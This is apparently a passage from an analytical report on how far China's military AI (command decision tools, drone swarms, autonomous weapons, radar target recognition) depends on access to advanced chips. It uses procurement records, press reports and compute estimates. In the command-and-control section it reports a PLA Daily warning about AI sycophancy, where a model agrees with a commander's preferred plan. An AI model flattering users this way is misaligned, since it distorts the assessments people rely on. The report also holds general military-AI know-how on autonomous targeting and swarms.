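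Nvidia's claim about the number of Chinese chips is better supported. If Huawei's 910C chips run at 60 per cent of an H100's speed, a hundred headquarters that made heavy use of AI agents would need about 91,000 of the chips. That is about 5 per cent of the Huawei chips that CSIS projected for 2024 and 2025, and Beijing could reserve that many for the military.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, takes the opposite view of how much American chips matter. Congress set up the commission to study the security risks of trade with China. According to Stan's *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (2026), the report describes China as trying to evade export controls to get the advanced chips that "underpin its intelligentization drive". It calls the compute gap between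 the two countries "substantial" and attributes most of it to the controls. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) adds that the commission ranks Huawei's and Cambricon's chips below those of Nvidia and AMD. But a gap with the United States does not by itself mean the PLA is short of chips.

Nvidia is probably right that the PLA could do most of its AI work without American chips, but wrong to suggest that it has no use for them. A unit that goes through several intermediaries to get an A100 must think the chip is worth the trouble. The most likely reasons are speed and software, since a laboratory whose programs run on CUDA can lose months moving them to Huawei's system. Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down the PLA's demand for its chips, while WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies and benefits from the attention.

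### The shift to Chinese chips

The PLA has begun to buy Chinese AI chips since 2020, when CSET found none in the public contracts. The Jamestown Foundation found that the military had awarded contracts to companies whose use of Huawei's AI chips was a key selling point. Many of the documents McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, in line with Beijing's push for self-sufficiency.

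A requirement for domestic technology can still allow a foreign AI chip, because it may apply only to the operating system, the main processor or the brand of the server. In the disguised orders that WireScreen found, military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, Chinese brands that the PLA approves.

Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200* describes documents in which seven institutions ask for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. Those are the H200's exact figures, and no Chinese chip matches them. The buyers may have wanted to get Nvidia chips while appearing to follow a rule to buy Chinese ones, or someone may have copied the numbers from a specification sheet. The universities named are civilian, but a military buyer under the same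 pressure to buy Chinese chips could do the same.

The PLA most likely uses both Nvidia and Chinese chips, with the Chinese share rising, but public notices cannot settle the proportions.

A rising share of Chinese chips would not mean that the controls have failed, since a unit loses time when it switches to Huawei. But each switch also gives Huawei a customer, as critics of the controls, including Huang, have long predicted.

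### How much compute this amounts to

By a rough calculation, the public requests add up to less than half of one per cent of the 4.6 million AI chips that CSIS forecast for China at the end of 2025. If each of the 540 records in the WireScreen study was for four chips, the average in CSET's 2020 contracts, the total would be 2,160. If each was for 32, the probable number in the January 2024 notice, the total would be about 17,300. Adding eight chips for every server in the defence university's cluster raises the upper figure to about 21,000.

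If all the chips were A100s, 2,160 of them would have the arithmetic capacity of about 680 H100s, and 21,000 would have that of about 6,600. By the earlier estimates, that would be enough for between one and twelve headquarters with heavy agent use. With all 21,000 chips in one place, the PLA could also repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about two weeks, but the buyers are scattered across the country and placed their orders over seven years.

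The PLA's stock of American chips could be smaller than this if many of the orders failed. It could also be much larger, because the records omit secret purchases and any chips that defence contractors own and use on the PLA's behalf. National smuggling estimates are consistent with a large hidden stock. Nanos and colleagues' estimate suggests that 750,000 to a million chips were smuggled. If one per cent of those went to the military, that would be 7,500 to 10,000 chips.

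Estimates of the illicit chip trade rarely separate out the military's share. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), for instance, estimates that Chinese companies "and the Chinese military" have obtained $10 billion worth of restricted chips, but gives no breakdown. The public records are consistent with many small installations for research, simulation and cyber work. They contain no sign of a PLA cluster with tens of thousands of American chips, though a cluster that size would almost certainly be secret.

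## How much does AI for command and control depend on compute?

A headquarters needs only a few AI servers for most of the command work that PLA units have publicly sought AI for. It would need far more to simulate thousands of possible battles in minutes, or to give every officer a team of AI agents. Chinese researchers are working on both, but no public record shows the PLA doing either on a large scale.

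### From reports to orders

A decision-support system turns incoming reports into options for a commander. Suppose a coastal headquarters receives four reports in one night. A radar station picks up an object moving at 18 knots, a patrol aircraft photographs a grey ship, a fishing crew radios about a warship, and a foreign news site reports a destroyer leaving port.

| Step | In the example | Usual software | Computing needed |
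|---|---|---|---|
| Take in | Translate the news story, turn the radio call into text, pick out times and places | Language and speech models | Moderate, grows with the volume |
| Fuse | Work out that all four reports concern one ship | Statistical tracking, small machine-learning models | Low |
| Describe | Put the ship on the map with a short summary | Mapping software, a language model | Low to moderate |
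| Predict | Estimate where the ship will be at dawn | Statistics, small models trained on past voyages | Low |
| Propose | Suggest sending a frigate, sending a drone or waiting, and play out each choice | A language model for drafts, simulation for tests | Low to very high |
| Pass on | Draft the order and send it to the units | A language model, ordinary messaging software | Low |

Fusion is the oldest part, and engineers have used its methods since the 1960s. The software predicts where each ship already on the map should be by now, compares new reports with that prediction and adjusts its estimate, giving more weight to more precise sensors. An ordinary processor can track thousands of ships this way. A language model would be a poor replacement. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026), a Zhengzhou University paper on automated planning, points out that general-purpose language models cannot precisely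 handle numerical constraints such as weapon ranges and ammunition limits. Language models are much better at reading and writing reports, which older software did badly.

Proposing options can take the most computing because the number of possible battles multiplies with each turn. If two sides each have five choices in each of ten turns, the battle can unfold in about 95 trillion ways. No computer can play them all, so planners test a sample. With fewer chips, they must use a smaller sample or a cruder simulation.

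### What PLA units have asked for

Some of the tools that PLA units requested in 2023 and 2024 would serve senior leaders. Probasco and colleagues describe requests for software that gathers news, social media posts and business data, and predicts social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. One unit wanted to tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain events and forecast where they would lead. Such tools need more computing as they process more data, but text requires little, and much less than video would. A million news articles of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, which is the amount six H100s could process in a day in the earlier example of a headquarters with 1,000 staff.

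Other tools would serve officers who direct fire. One unit asked for software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources by target location. Another wanted a "collaborative tactical cloud" to let land, sea and air forces share reconnaissance and fire support with little delay. The arms maker Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System has a similar purpose, and Defense One (2025) describes it as part of a network that the PLA's Information Support Force is building to combine data from operational units. Such tools depend at least as much on communications as on chips.

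Newer notices name particular language models. In August 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Language models routinely do most of these tasks, but DeepSeek's main models at the time handled only text, so comparing images would have required a separate vision model. Software for analysing flight paths usually works directly on the coordinates. The unit probably wanted the language model to call separate programs for these two tasks and explain their results.

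In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system", according to Prokerala's account of the House committees' report. The servers had to support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek, which suggests the system was still being built. One server with eight of Huawei's 910B chips could be enough to start, since the chips have 512 gigabytes of memory in total and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 336 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter.

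In May the PLA published a request for comments on a project that would use DeepSeek, Qwen and two other Chinese model families to write software and build agents. All four had to run on an internal military network without internet access. The request is the clearest public sign that the PLA wants agents, though developing them is a much smaller step than supplying them to whole headquarters.

Chinese institutions also want models made for military work. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, found a patent application from December 2024 in which a state-owned defence research institute proposed training a language model on satellite imagery, intercepted signals, reports from human sources and public information. Collecting and labelling that material would probably be harder than getting the chips to adapt an existing model.

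### 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds

The best-known Chinese claim about AI planning comes from Fu Yanfang's group at Xi'an Technological University, which said its system did in 48 seconds what would take human planners 48 hours. Accounts differ on what the system did. Reuters reported that it assessed 10,000 scenarios, but according to Defense Mirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025), it generated them. gmt8press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), which relays the university's own website, also describes automatic generation. A scenario here is the set-up for a simulated battle, including the terrain, the weather and the forces on each side. Producing 10,000 set-ups is much easier than working out who would win each battle.

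The human baseline is unclear too. Planners who produced all 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would have spent about 17 seconds on each, which is hard to believe. The university's comparison makes more sense if a commander needs 48 hours to arrange a single scenario, but then it compares one handmade scenario with 10,000 automatic ones that may have been much worse.

Given the speed, the model probably wrote some templates and ordinary software varied the terrain, weather and forces. A university could do that with one server. To write a fresh 500-token description of every scenario in 48 seconds, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 80 H100s at 10 per cent utilisation.

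Even a real time saving in the laboratory might bring little advantage in battle. Suppose a brigade needs six hours to plan an attack, two to brief its units and 16 to move them into place. Instant planning would cut the total from 24 hours to 18. A laboratory can start with complete and correct data, whereas a headquarters spends much of its time finding out where the enemy is and which reports are wrong. The accounts of the Xi'an work describe no contest in which officers with the system beat officers without it.

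The US Army makes a similar claim for its own experimental planning software, COA-GPT, which is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Savings of this size are therefore weak evidence of which military is ahead.

A smaller Chinese claim is easier to believe. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that an AI system made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults. The 90 per cent in the headline is the system's accuracy at identifying relevant information, not the share of its decisions that were right. 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts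 everyone* gives a bolder version of the story.

Press reports have exaggerated this kind of research before. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputes an earlier newspaper story and quotes a Chinese paper that calls its own work on a battlefield-awareness agent "a preliminary idea".

### Simulated opponents and commanders

Huang and colleagues published a much fuller test than the Xi'an group did. Their program divides planning among several agents. One explores routes, another assesses the situation, a third coordinates the aircraft, and a checker looks for breaches of hard limits before the plan goes ahead. The researchers tested the plans in a two-dimensional simulator, where bombers with fighter escorts attack a target behind layers of air defence. Against a simple opponent, the agents' plans succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with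 72 per cent for a single language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. The agents' plans also lost fewer aircraft.

When the researchers then gave the defenders a model trained to predict the paths of the most important attackers, the agents' success rate fell to 61 per cent. Working alone, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older DeepSeek-V3 each succeeded about 49 per cent of the time. Two newer Chinese models, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, succeeded only 13 per cent and 3 per cent of the time.

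These results suggest that a stronger general model is not always a better military planner. Google almost certainly used far more compute to train Gemini 3.1 Pro than DeepSeek used for V3, yet the two tied. Dividing the work among agents seems to have helped more than using a stronger model. Results from one simple simulator cannot settle the question, but a military with limited compute may be able to gain a good deal from better system design.

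Huang and colleagues also ranked seven plans by a language model's judgement, by human experts' judgement and by results in the simulator. The language model ranked one plan fourth because it read well. That plan came sixth in the simulator, where its forces flew into fire that the defenders had predicted. The researchers conclude that simulation is necessary. But the human experts, who saw only the plans, produced the same ranking as the simulator except that they swapped the top two. Good officers might therefore need less simulation, but the PLA doubts that it has enough such officers.

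Many other Chinese groups are working on similar problems. *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) and *Command-agent* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) explore language models that make command decisions in simulated wars. The first group works mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the second mainly at Tsinghua University. *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues) describes a command model from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The paper reports that the model has an advantage in understanding military terms, which is useful but far less than planning a battle would require.

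Some observers in Taiwan think Chinese systems can already do more. Chang's article on changes in Chinese wargaming, *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, names two AI decision systems, 戰顱 ("War Skull") and 先知 ("Prophet"). Chang warns that they can fill gaps in a commander's information and so find forces that Taiwan has hidden, and recommends feeding them false data. Taiwan's navy has good reason to plan for the worst, so the article is better evidence of Taiwanese concern than of how well the systems work.

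The PLA's own reports of using AI mostly concern training. An October 2026 article in its newspaper, the PLA Daily, described a drill at a Rocket Force brigade (Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026, *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*). The brigade had used AI to upgrade a simulator that copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a virtual battlefield and adds an "intelligent" enemy. In the drill, an unidentified aircraft approached at 1,000 metres, jamming failed to stop it, and a crew had to aim a weapon at it. The commander still judged the threat and gave the orders. AI also helped score the crews, showing who had reacted slowly or coordinated badly.

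A month earlier, the PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) mentioned an intelligent system in use during a live exercise at an army training base. The two articles are evidence that troops have at least trained with such systems, but not that the systems use much computing power. A program that plays the enemy and controls a few aircraft in a drill can follow fixed rules and run on an ordinary computer.

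### Which uses would a chip shortage affect?

A chip shortage would barely affect translation, summaries and drafting at one headquarters. The PLA's requests document these uses best. Serving many headquarters is harder. By the earlier estimates, heavy use of agents would take about 550 H100s at each headquarters, so in a shortage the PLA would have to choose which ones got agents. The May 2026 project shows that the PLA is interested in agents, but no public record shows how many people will use them.

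The number of chips a simulation needs depends as much on the deadline as on the amount of work. Suppose planners want to test 1,000 plans 100 times each against an opponent controlled by a 70-billion-parameter language model, which makes 50 decisions per battle and uses 1,000 tokens for each. Running at 30 per cent of their peak speed, 100 H100s would finish in about six and a half hours, which is fast enough for a campaign months away. If a commander needed the answer in ten minutes, the job would take about 3,900 H100s. An 8-billion-parameter model would cut this to about 450, and an opponent that follows fixed rules might need no AI chips at all.

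Training a special-purpose planner by trial and error takes compute to simulate a great many battles, but the finished model may need little compute to run. Huang and colleagues note that such models often perform badly with new platforms or weapons, so the developer may have to repeat the training when the enemy's equipment changes.

The most direct Chinese testimony on the effect of the controls comes from Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. He told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected the centre's AI research "to some degree". The admission carries some weight because a PLA officer has reason to play down the damage when talking to foreign reporters. But Zhu was describing research, and he did not indicate that any headquarters had gone without an AI tool.

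Other PLA researchers argue that DeepSeek has reduced the problem. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they say its efficient design makes advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's weaker chips. They are probably right that DeepSeek helps, but some details in their papers are doubtful. One group treats DeepSeek-V3 as a more compact alternative to R1, although the full versions of both have 671 billion parameters. Another puts DeepSeek's size at about an eighth of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

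### Why the PLA wants these tools, and what its writers fear

The PLA's shortage of experienced commanders has worsened at the top. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim argues that the purges and the turn to AI both stem from Xi's distrust of the army's competence. This is plausible, but distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because PLA units were requesting decision tools well before these investigations, and the US military, which has plenty of combat experience, wants such tools too.

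AI also suits a military that prefers to make decisions centrally. With a detailed picture of a distant battle and software that coordinates many units, senior officers can leave fewer decisions to the people on the spot. Central command would make good use of scarce chips, since one data centre could serve many units. But that data centre would be an obvious target, and units that lost their link to it would have only the AI they could run on their own computers.

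The PLA Daily has repeatedly insisted that the human commander must have the final say. Lim counted 45 articles that made this point in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of the growth reflects the newspaper's coverage of AI, which rose from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same period. Articles insisting on human authority rose only from about 5 per cent of that total to 6. A rule that the commander decides also does little good if a tired commander approves whatever the software ranks first.

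In June 2026 the newspaper warned of a less obvious danger, AI sycophancy, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. It arises partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A commander who already favours landing on one beach might ask about it and get a list of reasons for choosing it. The article warned that this could distort intelligence assessments and war games, and raise the risk of tactical and strategic miscalculation. That would defeat much of the purpose for the PLA, which wants the tool to make up for commanders' weak judgement.

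More chips would let a headquarters check for sycophancy, though they would not eliminate it. The staff could use a second model to generate objections to each plan, or test the plan against a simulated enemy. Either check can easily take more computing than the original answer, so a headquarters that is short of chips may be tempted to skip it.

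## How much do autonomous drones and vehicles depend on compute?

Most of the software that makes a drone autonomous can run on a small, cheap processor inside it. Developers need data centres mainly to train and test that software before the drone flies. Data centres would matter more if the PLA used large language models to direct groups of drones, a capability it has asked for but has not publicly shown.

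### Four levels of autonomy

Suppose 20 drones take off from a truck to search a valley for a missile launcher. Their software has to do four jobs.

| Level | In the example | Where the software runs | Computing in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Each drone finds its way up the valley | On board | Low, or moderate if it steers by camera |
| Formation keeping | The drones keep their distance and avoid collisions | On board, with radio links between drones | Very low |
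| Sharing tasks | They divide up the valley and cover for any drone that crashes | On board or in a ground station | Very low |
| Choosing a response | One finds a launcher and follows it, reports it or attacks it | On board, in a ground station or in an operator's head | Almost none to very high |

Keeping formation takes little arithmetic. In the 1980s the computer scientist Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock realistically by having each one keep clear of its neighbours, match their direction and stay close to them. If a drone in a group of 96 spends 20 operations on each of the others, 50 times a second, it needs about 95,000 operations a second, compared with 3 trillion for the ship detector in the earlier example.

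Dividing tasks among drones is almost as easy. A method from the 1950s finds the most efficient way to match drones to tasks, and the number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the number of drones. Matching 96 drones to 96 tasks takes roughly a million steps, which a phone can do in milliseconds. A large group of drones flying together is therefore poor evidence of advanced AI. Chinese light shows have flown more than 10,000 drones at once, on routes that a computer on the ground planned in advance.

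Choosing a response is the task whose compute needs vary most. A drone can follow a fixed rule, such as "attack anything labelled launcher", which takes almost no compute beyond that used for recognition. It can also run a small trained model, or send a description to a language model on the ground and wait for instructions.

A vehicle that relies on remote instructions needs a working radio link. In its study of 2020 contracts, CSET suggested that the PLA might put AI on board its vehicles to make up for weaknesses in its networks. It also found PLA units and laboratories focusing on autonomous vehicles for use under the sea, where the United States has long had an advantage. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle has to do nearly everything on its own.

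### Training a swarm

Developers need a lot of computing power when they train a swarm by trial and error. In the earlier example, one A100 trained a small control model for a single drone in under two hours. If 96 drones share such a model and each acts at every step, the same number of steps requires 96 times as much arithmetic, which would take about a week on the same chip. If each drone also has to interpret a camera image at every step, 100 A100s would need about a year.

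Developers can reduce the compute they need by training the image recognition separately and giving the swarm model only positions and labels. They may also need fewer steps, since 96 drones gather experience 96 times as fast as one. A university laboratory would probably have enough compute to train a swarm to manoeuvre, though a shortage of chips would still limit how thoroughly it could test the result.

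Chinese developers train drone swarms through reinforcement learning and repeated contests against an opponent. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises an article by a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company. The institute reports that swarms have moved to these methods from fixed programming, but that learning during a mission without human help remains unsolved. It gives no figures for the computing involved.

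### What would DeepSeek do in a vehicle?

Norinco's P60, the DeepSeek-powered vehicle unveiled in February 2025, can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour, according to Reuters. A language model writing 25 tokens a second would take four seconds to produce a 100-token instruction, during which a vehicle moving that fast would travel about 56 metres. Separate software almost certainly steers the P60, while DeepSeek might interpret orders or plan the route.

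The P60 may run on Chinese chips. Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems to military vehicles including Norinco's, said in a white paper that month that its own technology is built on Huawei chips. Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions.

A clearer sign of what the military wants is a PLA request, described by McFaul and Bresnick, for a DeepSeek-enabled command and control system for an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster". An operator of such a system might type "search the north bank and stay away from the village". The language model would turn this into a list of tasks, and ordinary software would assign them to vehicles and keep the vehicles apart.

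Running the full DeepSeek model on a command truck would take a server with about eight AI chips, the same as at a headquarters. A generator on the truck can supply the several kilowatts the server draws. A hundred trucks would need 800 chips, just over 0.1 per cent of Huawei's planned 910C output for 2026. A smaller version of the model might need only one chip per truck. China could therefore supply enough chips for this use of a language model even in a national shortage, although it is the most demanding one in the public record on unmanned vehicles.

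Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, has filed a patent application that uses DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" targets, meaning drones and light aircraft. The application does not settle whether a language model can react fast enough.

### What the demonstrations show

According to The Decoder, the PLA's September 2025 parade featured unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. Many of them were carried on trucks, so the parade revealed almost nothing about their software.

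In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. *PLA Watch #14* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reports that the drones' algorithms divided up the tasks and that the drones switched between scouting, diversion and attack. The university relied on data links as well as AI, so the test does not show how the swarm would behave without the links.

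In March CCTV showed CETC's Atlas system on a test range. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes the system picking out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets. A truck then launched drones, and one of them hit the command vehicle. The truck carries 48 drones and launches one every three seconds, so launching them all takes more than two minutes. One operator can control up to 96 drones.

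Picking the right target out of three is a weak test, because a random choice would be right a third of the time. CCTV showed one successful strike, and viewers cannot know how many attempts failed. An engineer explained the demonstration, so it is better evidence of what the developer can do than of what soldiers can do.

The table places the main items on the scale from ambition to routine use.

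| Item | Furthest step shown | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang's DeepSeek swarm, 2025 | 2, patent application | Whether anyone built it |
| Robot dogs that scout together and clear explosives, November 2024 | 3, procurement notice | Whether a supplier delivered them |
| DeepSeek command system for unmanned vehicles | 3, procurement notice | Whether the PLA awarded a contract |
| Norinco P60, February 2025 | None, as it is a company's product | Whether the PLA bought it |
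| Parade vehicles, September 2025 | 5, delivery, for the machines | What their software can do |
| University test with 200 drones, January 2026 | 2, research, with working hardware | Whether a combat unit will get it |
| Atlas, March 2026 | Developer's trial, short of step 6 | How it copes with jamming |
| Navy drill against attack drones, January 2026 | 6, exercise, for the drones | How much people steered them |

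PLA units train with drones, and Morris and colleagues conclude that drone warfare has become part of the annual training requirements. *When Drones Swoop* (2026), a China Military Online video from August, shows army drones scouting and striking an unmanned boat, but its caption doesn't mention AI.

Unmanned boats may be further along. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article in a US Army War College journal, describes L30 boats patrolling and intercepting together off Zhuhai, with decisions shared among them. Ruzic dates the exercise to March 2026 but lists it among exercises of 2024, and mostly accepts the claim of AI decision-making without question.

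### Which processors do the drones carry?

CCTV did not name the processor in the Atlas drones, and little is public about the processors in other Chinese military drones. Research prototypes give a better idea of the hardware such drones might use. In 2022 a group at Zhejiang University, a civilian institution, flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning. Each carried a Jetson Xavier NX, an Nvidia module from the same family as the Jetson Orin Nano in the earlier example.

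These modules can run software for targeting as well as navigation. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, September 2026) describes a Swedish start-up's drones, which use a small AI model on the Orin Nano to pick and bomb targets with no human input or outside communication. Software that chooses a response can therefore run on a processor far below the thresholds of the American chip rules.

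Russia's experience suggests that the separate ban on sales to military buyers is hard to enforce. Ruzic reports that, despite wide sanctions, Russia used smuggled Jetson modules for autonomous targeting in its Lancet attack drones. Dozens of these modules fit in a suitcase, while a server with eight data-centre chips weighs more than 100 kilograms.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported on 30 November that US officials were considering export controls on Jetson modules but had not decided which versions to cover. Robot makers that switched to Chinese alternatives would have to revise their software, adjust their AI models and retest everything, and the alternatives may be slower.

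A slower chip would often be good enough. Huawei's Ascend 310, a small chip from 2018, can perform up to 8 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws about 8 watts. The ship detector would use less than 40 per cent of that capacity. TSMC made the original, but SMIC has produced chips of a similar generation since 2019. The Hoover Institution judges that China can make "close-enough-to-leading-edge chips" for drones at home. It expects superior computing to become decisive in the long run, but thinks that for now the West needs an industrial strategy for drone components more than it needs dominance in chips.

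Small Chinese firms already sell finished modules. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Xuzhou Shuotai Technology advertised a vision module with "autonomous target recognition" for a small quadcopter. Hosford thinks the company is probably looking for PLA contracts.

Controls on small modules would therefore probably force Chinese developers to spend some months reprogramming and to accept somewhat lower performance. The effect might be largest in vehicles that process video from many cameras at once.

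### Does China lead in drone swarms?

Chen Yi-fan, a Taiwanese scholar of international relations, thinks China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Chen's reason, that the PLA has drone carriers "already in service". This evidence is doubtful because the *Sichuan*, the ship that Chinese sources call a drone carrier, began sea trials only in November 2025, and a ship can launch large drones without good swarm software.

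According to a study by the Modern War Institute at West Point, cited in the same article, the United States has a "commanding" lead in military AI overall, partly because it has more than 4,000 data centres and China has about 400. The number of data centres is just as weak a guide to swarms, because they need little from a data centre once they are flying.

China's advantage in manufacturing is better documented. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. Fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone programme had arrived by mid-2026, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence institute in London. Hosford adds that China is far ahead in batteries, which determine how far a small drone can fly and how much it can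 carry. A military that can replace hundreds of lost drones can tolerate less capable software in each one.

Jamming is the biggest unknown. CETC's engineers claimed in a 2026 state television video that their drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal". Drones can do this to some extent by following a plan set before take-off and watching one another with cameras. But CETC's own article from September lists resistance to jamming among the areas that still need breakthroughs. It reports that swarms of identical drones can recover from lost links, while groups that mix air, ground and sea vehicles still struggle to do so. It also says that small targets are hard to spot against cluttered backgrounds.

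CETC describes overlapping projects, repeated work and too much attention to hype in the industry. These complaints are more credible than its praise because CETC has an interest in selling swarms. Analysts cited in The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) warn of similar duplication in PLA brigades' efforts to defend against drones.

No war has yet tested the PLA's investment in drone swarms. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by the Washington-based Institute for the Study of War (ISW), notes that Russia and Ukraine have both experimented with swarms, but cheap, individually piloted drones still dominate. It argues that the PLA invested in swarms before 2022 and now sees the war in Ukraine as confirming that choice. The PLA may be preparing for the wrong kind of drone war, though ISW accepts that the PLA's approach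 could eventually prove better.

Some of the PLA's drone plans require very little AI. ISW cites a Reuters report that China has converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters, a 1950s design, into one-way attack drones with automatic flight controls. These could help exhaust Taiwan's air defences without any target recognition.

Chen's claim is plausible for the number of drones China could build and for what it has shown in public. It is unknown whether Chinese swarms would work better than American ones in a war, because the best American systems may also be secret. If China does lead, the most likely reasons are its factories and years of investment, and a shortage of advanced chips has not kept it from catching up.

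### Weapons that choose their own targets

Officers' doubts, as well as technology, may limit the PLA's use of autonomy. CSET found that some officers had expressed "serious reservations" about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. It also found that laboratories linked to the military were working on target recognition and fire control that such weapons could use. That work is compatible with the officers' reservations because the same software can also help a human gunner.

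Reuters notes that China's leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control, but China's formal position is narrower. In 2018 it told United Nations talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper listed five basic features of such a weapon: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the target or conditions, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

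Hardly any weapon a military would want has all five features. A drone that finds and attacks a radar by itself would fall outside the definition if its operator could call it back. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, with similar features, and acceptable ones that remain under human control. Whether a weapon is acceptable under this proposal depends largely on what counts as human control.

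Approving each attack individually is slow with a large swarm. If one operator supervises 96 drones and takes ten seconds to check each target, approving 96 attacks takes 16 minutes. To save time, the operator could approve a group of targets at once, or set an area and a type of target in advance and let the drones choose which targets to attack within those limits. Jamming is another reason to let drones decide alone, because a drone that has lost its link must otherwise give up the attack. The processor this requires is already small and cheap, so a shortage of advanced chips would do little to stop the PLA from allowing it.

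## How much does target recognition depend on compute?

Most of the target recognition that PLA units have publicly requested needs little compute. A small detector takes hours to train and runs on a cheap chip. It fails mainly because its developers had too few labelled examples of the targets and conditions found in the field, and having more chips does not provide those examples. Compute matters more for simulating how an enemy's equipment appears in sensor data, and for searching large areas with models that handle both images and language.

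### From an echo to a label

Suppose a satellite passes over a busy strait at night. It carries synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. This gives a sharp image even in the dark and through cloud. Software cuts the image into tiles, and a detector compares the patterns in each tile with those it learned from its training images. The detector labels each match and gives it a confidence score.

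A detector can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training images, so the score is not the probability that the label is right. The user also has to choose a score threshold, and lowering it finds more ships but produces more false alarms.

False alarms are a serious problem because warships are rare. Suppose the strait contains 1,000 ships, ten of them warships. A detector that flags 90 per cent of the warships and 2 per cent of the other ships will flag nine warships and about 20 merchant ships, so more than two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

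An analyst or another sensor therefore has to check the results. Most merchant ships broadcast their identity and position over a system called AIS, so software can compare each radar contact with the broadcasts. However, crews sometimes switch AIS off or send false data. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for software that learns the normal patterns of ship traffic, which would make an unusual ship easier to notice.

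### Why high scores can mislead

For decades, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s with images of ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks classify about 99 per cent of the images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the middle of every image, including the whole vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining thin frame of ground. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A network can therefore score well on MSTAR by learning the ground around each vehicle.

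Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology built a harder test, described in *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). It uses radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, including a city, a factory and a wood. Eight people spent six months collecting the images with a drone, and 16 more spent about four months labelling and checking them. The team counts 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this includes each one twice, in two coordinate systems. The table shows the best accuracy any of ten methods achieved, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing.

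| How the test images differed from the training images | Best accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Similar scenes and angles | 96.4 |
| Different radar band | 89.2 |
| New, more cluttered scenes | 33.6 |
| Other sides of the vehicle, after training on a sixth of the compass | 29.0 |
| View from 60 degrees above the horizontal, after training at 15 degrees | 21.3 |

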